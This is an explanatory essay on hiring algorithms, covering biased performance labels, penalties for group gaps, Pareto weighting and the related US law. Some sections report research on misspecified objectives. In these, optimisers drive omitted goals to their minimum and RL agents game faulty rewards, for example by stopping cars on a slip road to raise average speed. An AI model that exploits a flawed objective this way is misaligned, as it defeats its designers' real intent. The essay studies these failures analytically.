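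A desk near the manager might really improve someone's work. In this example, including desk location would reduce the squared error only if the desk improved the work by more than about 0.38, nearly as much as it directly raises the mark.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a US county between 2013 and 2019. Nobody records undetected crime, so they simulated it under different assumptions. Leaving out the area of arrest improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and criminal record. Including it was better if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The records could not show which assumption was right. An engineer can calculate how an input relates to the stand-in, but needs outside knowledge to judge how it relates to the real target.

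Purely random errors are an exception. If the proxy equals the construct plus an error unrelated to any input, extra inputs cannot make the ideal predictor worse. The interview errors in the phone example do not meet this condition if the type of interview is an input, because their size depends on it. However, they average zero in both groups, so they do not bias the model's estimates of average quality.

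### Records shaped by earlier decisions

Even accurate marks can mislead, because the firm's earlier decisions determined which marks exist. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in a target, including measurement error. The other four arise when a decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it, as hiring decisions do.

| Source of bias | How it might arise in the call centre |
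|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Managers give higher marks to people who sit near them |
| Intervention effects | The firm gave weak recruits a mentor, so weak applications seem to lead to decent marks |
| Selective labels | Nobody has a mark for the applicants the firm turned away |
| Selection bias | Recruiters turned away most applicants without a degree, so the model has few of them to learn from |
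| Confounding | Recruiters made exceptions for people who interviewed well, and nobody recorded the interviews |

The last three compound each other. The few recruits without a degree were exceptional in ways the model's inputs don't record, and the model may generalise from them to everyone without one.

The same mechanism can make a model favour the group that recruiters are prejudiced against. Suppose men and women are equally able and recruiters judge ability accurately, but they hire every man who is above average and only women who are at least half a standard deviation above it. The women they hire average 1.14 standard deviations above the mean and the men 0.80. A model trained on these hires, and given the applicants' sex but not what the recruiters saw, will overrate women relative to men. Prejudice against women in the managers' marks would have the opposite effect. A firm with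 both kinds of prejudice could not tell from its records which one was stronger.

Inconsistent recruiters can make hiring records more useful. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) uses a formal model of screening to show that an algorithm can remove a bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. When recruiters occasionally hire someone they would usually refuse, the firm learns how such people perform. If recruiters never make these exceptions, the algorithm will copy their bias or make it worse.

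### Goals that the target leaves out

A target can also be accurate and complete but still too narrow. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. In a simulation, the algorithm's decisions reduced crime by up to 24.8% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime.

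A judge may care about more than the overall crime rate, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. Comparing judges with the algorithm on overall crime alone would then penalise judges for decisions they made to serve those other goals. Economists call this omitted payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for it by checking other outcomes, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. This is good evidence that the outcomes they checked did not bias the comparison, but it could not rule out bias from an outcome nobody had recorded.

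In hiring, the problem could arise if a vendor showed that its model's picks earn an average mark of 4.1, compared with 3.9 for the recruiters' picks. The recruiters might still have been doing the better job if they were also looking for people who would stay longer than a year.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much damage can result from omitting a goal. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person can describe only some of the attributes to a machine, which then changes the world step by step to increase a proxy utility that depends only on the described attributes.

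Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system raises the first two evenly at the expense of the other two, the total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four values are 5. But the objective is still rising at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start. The final total would be the same if the objective contained any other pair of attributes.

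The system can settle only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum. As long as one is above its minimum, the system can score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The recommender's loss is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use up attention too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is unlimited. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad overall. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, whatever method the machine uses. The first condition typically holds when each attribute gives diminishing returns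 on the resources spent on it.

### The remedies, and how far the theorem applies to hiring

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to forbid the machine to change any attribute outside its objective, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A reviewer in the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), pointed out that this makes sense only if nothing else is changing. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the objective, the machine has to keep cutting it back to hold its height constant.

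The second remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. If the machine can waste resources, it might do unlimited harm before the first revision, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes any, the person can choose an objective made up of the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. Small steps are then sure to help, and the person revises the objective before further steps start to do harm. When the two remedies are combined, the process reaches the best attainable state if each new objective consists of the attributes with the highest and lowest benefit per unit of resource.

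The same reviewer's other objection seems more serious. To know which attributes currently matter most, the person has to know the true utility function, and someone who knew that could give it to the machine. Another option is to limit how hard the machine optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss it. In the recommender example this would mean stopping at 20, but someone measuring only revenue and engagement quality would not know when to stop.

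For hiring, the theorem's assumptions are mostly too pessimistic. A hiring system chooses among applicants and cannot change them, so the worst it can do is hire the worst applicants. An applicant's good qualities also don't have to compete for a fixed resource. The effect on a quality the score omits, such as patience, depends on how that quality correlates with the score among applicants. If the firm hires the top 10% by score and the correlation is 0.2, its hires are on average 0.35 standard deviations more patient than the pool. If the correlation is −0.2, they are 0.35 standard deviations less patient, and if it is zero, they are about as patient as the pool.

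The assumption that more is always better also fails for diversity if the firm wants balance.

The model becomes more realistic once people react to the system. Applicants have limited time, and those who learn what the score rewards may spend it raising their score instead of getting better at the job. Revising the objective then helps only if the firm notices in time, but the call centre waits a year for its first marks. Social media feeds fit the assumptions better than hiring does, because a feed draws on an enormous supply of posts and their writers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards.

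### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when a faulty objective is optimised more strongly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to increase a reward. In simulators, the agents controlled cars, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played an Atari game. The researchers trained them on nine faulty rewards and scored them on the intended ones.

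They sort the faults into three kinds. An objective has the wrong weights when it contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. It has the wrong concept, which they call ontological misspecification, when it uses a different quantity to capture what the designer wants. They also include in this second class a reward that ignores the political cost of epidemic rules, so the class covers both the bad targets and some of the missing goals described earlier. An objective has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter.

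| Fault | Possible example in the call centre | Rewards tested | Rewards for which intended performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too little weight on short calls | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Managers' marks in place of solved problems | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Ratings of weekday calls only | 1 | 1 |

Nine rewards, all designed by the researchers, are too few to show how often each kind of fault does harm. Still, the pattern is plausible, because an underweighted goal still has some influence on the agent, unlike a missing one.

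One of the harmful rewards replaced average commute time with average speed on a road where cars merge onto a highway. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The average speed went up because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made the average commute longer.

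In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly in this way as the networks grew, and the change was hard to predict from earlier results. In most cases, the faulty and intended rewards also had a strong positive correlation. The predictive validity that employers rely on is a correlation too, so a score can track good work well among ordinary applicants and still fail among the unusual ones that a more powerful model ranks at the top. The analogy is imperfect because Pan and colleagues' agents could invent new behaviour, while a screener can only reorder applicants.

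Some faulty rewards did no harm. In the Atari game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored well on points, which they earned by passing checkpoints. Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on what else can raise its value. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recommender systems that predict clicks to try to identify preferences, which works badly when people click mindlessly.

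A small fault in the reward can do serious damage when a system acts over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose reward gives slight credit for an intermediate stage that is useful only for reaching the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the intermediate stage forever. Similarly, a recruiting agent that earned a little credit for every promising conversation might keep candidates talking and never fill the post. A screener that scores each application once would not have this problem, because it has no intermediate stage to stay at.

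### Testing a target against something else

Guerdan and colleagues separate the choice of a target from the training of a model to predict it. Engineers can measure the model's accuracy on records they held back from training, but even high accuracy doesn't validate the choice of target, because nobody has recorded the construct that the target stands in for.

A firm can partly check a proxy by training the model on it and testing whether the model's scores predict other proxies. If a model trained on managers' marks also predicts how often a caller's problem stayed solved, the marks probably capture something real. The evidence is weaker if both records share a bias, as they would if managers sent the easy calls to people they like. The firm can also check whether two managers would give the same person the same mark, but managers who agree may share a prejudice.

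Researchers sometimes simulate a biased target to test whether their method still works. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design the simulated bias to suit the method, which can make them overconfident about how well it will work in practice.

Guerdan and colleagues take a thought experiment called the Oracle Test from work on child-welfare screening. People using the test ask what concerns would remain if the model predicted its target perfectly. In the call centre, these would include the managers' prejudices and the people who leave after a year. Lipton reasons in much the same way about why people ask for explanations. The test requires no data, but it can only reveal problems that the people using it think of.

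Sensitivity analysis starts from a suspected bias and works out how large it would have to be to change the decision. Among the ten applicants, hiring a second person from group B appears to result in a loss of 0.06, which disappears if the managers underrate group B by at least that much. The firm therefore only needs to know whether the bias is that large, not its exact size. It could ask someone who doesn't know the call handlers to rate a sample of recorded calls, and compare those ratings with the managers' marks.

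## Studies on applicant records: what smaller group gaps cost in predicted performance

The frontiers so far came from invented applicants or from averages of published studies. To measure how much predicted performance a particular employer loses by narrowing a group gap, researchers need records that link applicants' answers, group membership and later performance. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) used such records to test a penalty term. All five authors worked at HireVue, which sells video-interview software, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

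The records cover 32,989 people who applied to one US organisation to teach in primary and secondary schools. Each applicant recorded answers to four questions, and human raters judged the recordings. The organisation had performance ratings for 13,518 of the people it hired. Software transcribed the interviews, which averaged 1,686 words, and the researchers turned each transcript into 16,285 inputs. Most of these record only whether the applicant used a particular word. The other 768 come from RoBERTa, a language model that represents what words mean in context. The researchers left out facial expressions and tone of voice.

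They trained the model on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. Its loss has three terms:

L = Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)² + α Σ wⱼ² + β Σ (s̄ₖ − s̄)²

The first term is the squared error between each teacher's rating yᵢ and score sᵢ. The second is the sum of the squared input weights wⱼ. With more inputs than rated teachers, a model could fit the ratings by chance, and this term makes that less likely by keeping the weights small. The third squares the difference between each group's average score s̄ₖ and the overall average s̄. It covers men, women, four ethnic groups and two age bands at once, and β is its penalty weight.

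The third term does not use ratings, so the researchers were able to reduce the gaps among all applicants, including those the organisation never hired. However, they could measure errors only among people with ratings.

### What each step cost

| Penalty weight β | Validity | Average group gap (d) | Black–White gap (d) | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | −0.342 | −0.617 | 0.36 |
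| 0.3 | 0.543 | −0.235 | −0.412 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.521 | −0.138 | −0.240 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.501 | −0.071 | −0.128 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.488 | −0.036 | −0.071 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.482 | −0.020 | −0.046 | 0.94 |

The average gap covers five comparisons: Black, Latinx and Asian applicants are each compared with White applicants, older applicants with younger ones, and men with women. The impact ratios are calculated from the Black–White gaps, assuming normally distributed scores and a cut-off that passes 20% of White applicants.

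The first reductions in the average gap lower validity only slightly. Between weights of 0 and 0.3, validity falls by about 0.012 for each 0.1 reduction in the gap. Between 0.3 and 10, it falls by about 0.028 for the same reduction, and above 10 hardly any gap remains. The frontier that De Corte and colleagues calculated from meta-analyses had the same shape.

In the table, the impact ratio first passes 0.8 at a weight of 3. If the organisation hired the top fifth of applicants by score at that weight, the hires' ratings would average 0.70 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.78 with no penalty. That is a loss of about 0.07 points on a rating scale where the average teacher got 2.24. Because a weight's effect depends on the data, Rottman and colleagues recommend trying a range of weights and plotting the results.

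The gaps are slightly uncertain because HireVue's software inferred each applicant's group from their name and a still image, with a reported accuracy of 99% for sex, 91% for age band and 87% for ethnicity. Rottman and colleagues think the misclassifications made the original gaps look smaller and the penalty less effective.

The penalty also applies only to average scores, not to the spread of scores within each group, so an employer would still need to check the impact ratio at its own cut-off.

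### Removing inputs instead

Vendors often say they reduce gaps by removing the inputs that cause them. To test this, Rottman and colleagues divided each input's contribution to the group gaps by its importance to the predictions. They removed the 100 inputs with the highest ratios, retrained the model and repeated the process 40 times.

Removing 4,000 inputs, about a quarter of the total, left a Black–White gap of −0.073 and a validity of 0.418. The penalty produced nearly the same gap with a validity of 0.488. Removing 1,000 inputs resulted in a larger gap and lower validity than a penalty weight of 1.

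One reason is that removal discards an input entirely, whereas a penalty can just shrink its weight. The other is that removing an input doesn't change the loss the model is trained to minimise. Rottman and colleagues point out that if men receive lower ratings, a phrase like "my husband" can help a model predict ratings because it suggests that the speaker is a woman. Without that phrase, the model can still lower its loss by using other clues to the speaker's sex, which a penalty would make less useful.

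A penalty on group gaps can also make a model reward an input that is linked to group membership, if doing so narrows the gaps. One input in the study had a small negative weight in the original model, and raising that weight would narrow the gaps. The weight became positive at a penalty of 0.3 and had more than tripled by a penalty of 10. Applicants gained points for that input largely because of which groups it favoured.

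### What the ratings can show

This study's target is a single-item rating of how good a teacher seemed to be. The item's wording is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge what it measured. On average, Black teachers scored 0.444 standard deviations lower than White teachers, and teachers aged 40 or over scored 0.333 standard deviations lower than younger teachers.

With no penalty, the standardised Black–White gap was 0.617 in the model's scores, compared with 0.444 in the ratings. The model did not necessarily exaggerate the difference in ratings. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 328 articles, explains that a model can reproduce each group's average correctly and still widen the standardised gap, because its scores vary less than the ratings do. Here, multiplying 0.617 by the validity gives a predicted gap of about 0.34 standard deviations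 of the ratings, which is less than the actual 0.444. The gaps in scores and ratings also cover different people, since the scores include applicants whom the organisation turned away. But the 0.617 gap determines how many people from each group pass a cut-off.

The penalty also increases what psychologists call predictive bias, where the same score goes with different average performance in different groups. With no penalty, Black teachers' ratings were about 0.13 standard deviations lower than those of White teachers with the same score. At a penalty weight of 10, they were 0.41 lower. The increase was nearly unavoidable because the penalty almost equalised the groups' scores while their ratings stayed unequal.

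Whether this is a fault depends on whether the ratings are accurate. If they are, the penalised model overrates Black applicants, and the lost validity means lower teaching quality. If the raters were prejudiced, the penalty has kept some of their prejudice out of the scores. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

The answer also affects how much the penalty reduces accuracy. Suppose Black and White teachers are equally good, and the raters mark every Black teacher down by the full 0.444. A rough calculation for these two groups alone puts the correlation between scores and true quality at 0.52 with no penalty, 0.52 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.49 at a weight of 10. The light penalty would then leave the correlation unchanged, and the heavy one would lower it by about 0.03 instead of 0.07. That remaining loss occurs because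 the heavy penalty makes the model slightly worse at ranking people within each group.

The study is therefore good evidence that a penalty can shrink the gaps in scores while only slightly reducing how well the model predicts ratings. It is much weaker evidence about how well applicants would teach, because a model trained on the words people use in interviews might predict who will come across as a good teacher without predicting whose pupils will learn most.

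### Gains that shrink in new samples

HireVue had thousands of rated teachers, but many employers have only a few hundred rated employees. Suppose an employer has tested 500 employees, a quarter of them from a minority group. The measured gap on each test has a standard error of about 0.10, so a true gap of 0.3 could easily be measured as 0.2 or 0.4. A program that optimises the weights will give more weight to tests whose gaps happen to be small in this sample. Among new applicants, those gaps will tend to be wider than in the sample, and the gain in diversity smaller.

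In *Diversity shrinkage*, Song, Wee and Newman (2017) simulated this problem for Pareto-optimal weights. Shrinkage was sizeable in samples of 500 or fewer when the weights combined cognitive tests with other measures, such as personality tests, but usually negligible with as few as 100 people when they combined only different kinds of cognitive test. It was also larger where the frontier showed a big improvement in diversity, so the points with the largest apparent gains are the least reliable.

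When the weights are set on a sample of at least 100 people, Pareto-optimal weights still typically beat equal weights in new samples. This is more encouraging than De Corte, Lievens and Sackett's later finding that fixed weights may do as well in pools of up to 500 applicants. The results do not necessarily conflict, since chance affects both the sample used to set the weights and the applicant pool where the employer uses them.

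Song, Tang and colleagues (2023) developed two corrections in *Adverse Impact Reduction and Job Performance Optimization via Pareto-Optimal Weighting*. One is a formula that estimates how far the whole frontier will shrink. The other is a version of Pareto weighting that discourages extreme weights, as the second term of HireVue's loss does.

HireVue's figures already allow for some shrinkage because they come from records the researchers held back from training. But Hickman and colleagues rank a single random split of one sample as the least rigorous check of this kind, and testing the model on people who applied later as the most rigorous.

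*Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the penalty works in more typical settings. Its simulations varied the number of tests, their validity and group gaps, the sample size and the share of minority members. Compared with ordinary regression and equal weights, the penalty frequently gave similar validity and consistently reduced the risk of adverse impact. It did about as well as De Corte and colleagues' procedure overall, and better in samples of fewer than 150 people when the model used answers to individual questions. It was also more practical with many inputs, which slow the older procedure. In six real assessments, the penalty again gave similar validity with a lower risk of adverse impact.

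These results suggest that the method does not depend on HireVue's data or on having thousands of employees. They do not establish whether the performance measures were fair.

### When the model has to guess

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, are more pessimistic. They prove that if a model cannot see group membership, the best trade-off between performance and the impact ratio comes from ranking applicants by

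E[Y | X] + λ · Pr(minority | X)

The first part is the applicant's performance, predicted from their answers X. The second is a bonus λ multiplied by the probability, estimated from the same answers, that the applicant belongs to the minority group.

This guess can be wrong about individuals. In the earlier example with ten applicants, group B's second applicant scored 0.74 and group A's fourth scored 0.70. Suppose λ is 0.10 and, based on their answers, the estimated chance of being from B is 20% for the applicant from B and 70% for the applicant from A. Their totals become 0.76 and 0.77, so the applicant from A moves ahead. The bonus was meant to help group B, but it harms a member of B whose answers resemble those of group A. If group A has the higher average performance, the people harmed in this way are often the strongest applicants from B.

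Zhang and colleagues ran 4,320 simulations of hiring with five common measures, including a cognitive test and a structured interview. They found statistically significant predictive bias in 90% of the simulations. In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced validity from 0.48 to 0.37. At 0.7, more than a fifth of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected lost their places to other applicants.

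That is a loss of 23% in validity. In HireVue's data, raising the impact ratio from 0.36 to 0.70 lowers validity by only 6%. The number of inputs may explain much of the difference. With thousands of words as inputs, many combinations can probably predict ratings almost equally well, but a model with five measures has few alternatives to the ones with large gaps. An employer that uses a handful of tests should probably expect a loss closer to the simulated one.

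Zhang and colleagues treat predictive bias as unfair by definition, as is usual in selection research. This view assumes that the performance measure is sound.

Their article also reports a test of oversampling, which means adding copies of some records to the training data. The records came from 2,501 applicants for jobs in a US service industry, and the models predicted whether the employer had passed each applicant to the next stage. The researchers copied the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants until all groups had the same success rate in the training data. In the most accurate model, the impact ratio rose from 0.715 to 0.747 for Black applicants and from 0.611 to 0.649 for Hispanic applicants. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%.

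Even training data that favoured the minority groups, with success rates 1.4 times those of White applicants, raised the ratio for all non-White applicants by only 0.10. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, so the small loss of accuracy does not show that the model chose worse workers. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model reproducing those decisions perfectly could not reduce adverse impact.

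### Several groups and several ratings

A frontier with one performance measure and two groups is a curve, but employers have more groups to consider and often more than one performance measure. Geden and Andrews (2021), in *Fair and Interpretable Algorithmic Hiring Using Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization*, optimised for six to eight goals at once. They worked at Modern Hire, another vendor, and used records of 377 managers, 922 sales staff and 416 bankers at large companies.

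The performance goals were separate ratings by supervisors, such as whether they would hire the person again. Women, Black employees and Latinx employees each had a separate fairness goal. The program began with random sets of weights on five or six test scores, altered them repeatedly and kept those that no other set beat on every goal. The weights had to add up to one and be multiples of 0.05 so that the formula would be easy to explain. The program then discarded any set that broke the four-fifths rule for any of the groups in the training data.

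Geden and Andrews compared the results with weights that psychologists had chosen for the same tests as part of their normal work. The program's best sets of weights predicted performance at least as well as the psychologists' weights and were fairer to all three groups. The comparison slightly favoured the psychologists, because they had seen all the records, including those used to test the weights.

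The samples were small, though. The researchers included any group with more than 30 members, so a test set with 30% of the records might have had only about ten people from one of the smaller groups. One or two people could then noticeably change that group's impact ratio. An employee's several ratings could also all reflect the same supervisor's prejudice.

Geden and Andrews did not test combined groups such as Black women, and HireVue's penalty did not cover them either. A model can give women and men the same average score, and Black and White applicants the same average score, while giving Black women low scores.

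### Group data in training but not in scoring

All these methods use group membership to build the scoring rule, but none needs it to score a new applicant. Rottman and colleagues conclude that their methods are therefore not disparate treatment. Zhang and colleagues add that test designers have long done this by hand, checking a draft test for adverse impact and changing its contents or weights before using it.

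Hickman and colleagues also think the practice is probably lawful in the United States. In their view, an employer may use group data to assemble a training sample, add a penalty to the loss or choose between finished models, but may not use it to score applicants or adjust their scores. They read *Ricci* as a reason to make any changes before the system goes into use. They reject the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that separate models for separate groups could be lawful. But as of 2024 they knew of no court ruling on the use of group data in training. They relied partly on advice that the EEOC gave in 2023.

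Other lawyers are less confident. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) sets out the range of opinion. Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special justification. Jason Bent thinks race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang say such methods necessarily take race into account, which may conflict with affirmative action law. Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination. In the case Fagan's title refers to, the Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions in 2023 and repeated that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

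Zhang and colleagues' formula makes this objection harder to dismiss. The applicant's race is not an input to the screener, but the best possible score still includes a bonus for probably belonging to a minority. A rejected White applicant could argue that this is race-based scoring that uses an estimate of race. The employer could reply that everyone who gives the same answers gets the same score, and that an ordinary model also uses clues to group membership whenever they help it predict ratings. They disagree about whether discrimination depends on the screener's inputs or on the engineer's reasons for choosing its weights.

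Fagan proposes comparing models by how strongly their inputs stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and removing such inputs if accuracy does not suffer. Removing inputs fits this test more naturally than a penalty does, since a penalty can increase the weight on an input because of who uses it. If courts adopted the test, employers might have to remove inputs, which did worse than a penalty on HireVue's data.

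If an employer uses no penalty, a rejected Black applicant could present the model with a weight of 0.3 as an equally effective alternative. Rottman and colleagues found that this weight cut the Black–White gap by a third with no statistically significant loss of validity. Past cases suggest this argument would be hard to win. King and Wang (2024) document that courts have rejected alternatives proposed by plaintiffs but approved those that employers proposed as voluntary affirmative action plans. They argue that AI can now find alternatives that increase the representation of women and minorities with less risk of breaking the law.

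The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion makes that prospect doubtful for race, because the purpose of β is to change the balance between groups. An employer that replaces a poor performance rating with a better one can justify the change without relying on that balance.

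## Studies on applicant records and field trials: changing what the system predicts

A firm that distrusts its performance ratings would do best to replace them, but it often has no better data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make better choices with flawed records, mostly by limiting a model's inputs or changing which applicants it learns from.

### How prejudice passes from scores to predictions

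Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, added a known bias to real scores and measured how much of it a model picked up. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy in the 2025–26 round. Admissions officers had given each application a score from 4 to 20, mostly between 10 and 17, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then raised the men's scores by b points on average and lowered the women's by the same amount, for values of b between 0 and 2.5. When b is 2.5, a man and a woman with the same original score end up five points apart on average.

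The researchers trained models on the altered scores and evaluated them against the original ones. The first models used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document to represent its meaning. Each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts became about 1,000 numbers, and gender was not an input.

To measure how much gender still affected the predictions, the researchers used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns, titles and single-sex clubs. The audit bias is the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the female ones.

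A model that cannot see an applicant's gender has to infer it. Let π be the probability, given the other inputs, that the applicant is a man. The best prediction of the altered score is then

(prediction of the original score) − b + 2b·π

An applicant who is certainly a woman loses b points, one who is certainly a man gains b, and the rest fall in between. Subtracting the prediction for the female version of an application from that for the male version, and averaging, gives

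audit bias = audit bias with the original scores + 2b·(π for the male version − π for the female version)

The model therefore reproduces prejudice in proportion to how well its inputs encode gender. With text embeddings, the difference in brackets averaged 0.91, so the model reproduced 91% of the added gap. When b is 1, this is 1.8 points. The audit bias is only about 1.2 points because a model trained on the original scores favoured women by about 0.6. The formula assumes that the bias depends only on gender, which is true here by design.

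If the programme had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women would have fallen steeply as b rose, to almost zero at b = 2.5. The class would also have become weaker by the original scores, because less qualified men would have displaced better qualified women.

### Limiting the inputs to what experts look for

Removing names and pronouns before training only partly hides gender. Isley and colleagues tested how well each set of inputs predicts gender, using the AUC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be a man than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC was 99.6% for the full text and 81.3% for the redacted text.

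Redaction also prevents an audit that only swaps names and pronouns from detecting bias. The male and female versions of an application are identical once redacted, so the audit bias is exactly zero, but the model can still mark women down by using subtler clues.

Isley and colleagues instead gave the model only what admissions officers consider relevant. They drew up 396 criteria from the programme's scoring guide and from watching the officers at work. Most concern information in transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects. Others include the strength of a recommendation and the clarity of an essay. A language model assessed every application on each criterion. The resulting list of numbers, which the researchers call a rubric embedding, predicts gender with an AUC of only 61.7%.

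Models trained on the criteria had almost no audit bias at any value of b. They selected the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores of all the methods compared. Adding the text embeddings to the criteria improved predictions of the altered scores but worsened predictions of the original ones, the pattern that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition describes.

An alternative, averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, produced weaker classes with substantially fewer women. The text model's slight preference for women did not reflect favouritism by the officers, whose scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants who were alike on the criteria. Isley and colleagues think the model used gender as a proxy for merits the embeddings had missed, and that averaging removed the credit women received for those merits.

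They suggest that a similar gap in the inputs could explain why Amazon's résumé tool penalised the word "women's", which people usually blame on prejudiced hiring records. A model can learn such a penalty even from fair records if its inputs omit something that matters for the job and differs between men and women.

The criteria do not keep out a bias that favours something they include. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of them men, and lowered everyone else's. The criteria include an applicant's subject, so the model learned to overvalue those three subjects. Its audit bias stayed near zero, and it still chose more women than the text model did. But its classes got weaker as the bias grew, until they were worse than the text model's. In the call centre, a list of criteria that included willingness to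 work late might keep a manager's dislike of women out of the scores, but it could not keep out the manager's fondness for people who stay late.

The main test favours this method because the criteria came from the officers' own guide and the officers' scores served as the truth. A model restricted to what officers look for should be good at recovering what they decided. Isley and colleagues ran a more persuasive test on a different outcome, first-year grades in core quantitative courses for students who enrolled in 2024. Models trained on the criteria again chose students with higher actual grades than the text models did. When the list was cut to a random tenth of the inputs, the audit bias stayed near zero but the selected classes were weaker.

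### When inconsistent recruiters help

According to Cowgill's theory, a model can correct recruiters' bias only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. A small example shows how much inconsistency that takes.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly has to pick one of two applicants to interview. One went to a famous college and has a 20% chance of passing the interview. The other went to an obscure college and has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers the famous college but is inconsistent, and picks the better applicant with probability q. The firm's records count an applicant as a success only if the firm made an offer, so everyone the recruiter passed over counts as a failure. A model trained on these records learns a success rate of 0.6q for the obscure college and 0.2(1 − q) for the famous one, and always picks the higher. It chooses the better applicant if q is above 0.25. In general the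 condition is

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ is the better applicant's chance of passing and p₀ is the other's.

If the recruiter picks the better applicant 30% of the time, 32% of interviews end in a pass. The model then always picks the better applicant, which raises the pass rate to 60%. If the recruiter picks the better applicant only 20% of the time, the model always picks the weaker one, and the pass rate falls from 28% to 20% because the recruiter's occasional better picks are lost.

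Small differences between applicants are harder to learn about. If the better applicant's chance of passing were 30% instead of 60%, q would have to exceed 0.4.

Prejudice among the interviewers is a more serious problem. Suppose they pass only a fraction g of the obscure-college graduates who deserve to pass. The model then compares 0.6gq with 0.2(1 − q). Even if the recruiter picks at random (q = 1/2), the model will choose wrongly whenever g is below a third. Cowgill shows that beyond some level of prejudice in the grading, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will make the model less biased.

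The theory also gives a reason to distrust a good fit to recruiters' past decisions. A model fits best where recruiters were consistent, which is where it has the least chance of improving on their decisions.

### A trial that overrode the screeners at random

Cowgill tested a model of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. Engineers had trained it on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer, without adjusting for the screeners' choice of whom to interview. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of the flagged applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the rest went to the human screeners as usual. The screeners, interviewers and applicants did not know about the experiment.

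Without any override, about half of the flagged applicants got an interview. The automatic interviews raised that by 30 percentage points, and most of the others had already withdrawn. Since only chance separates the two halves, the difference between them reveals how the people whom screeners would have rejected perform:

pass rate of rejected applicants = (extra offers) / (extra interviews)

This came to 37%. Cowgill reports that applicants whom only the model chose were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than applicants whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted.

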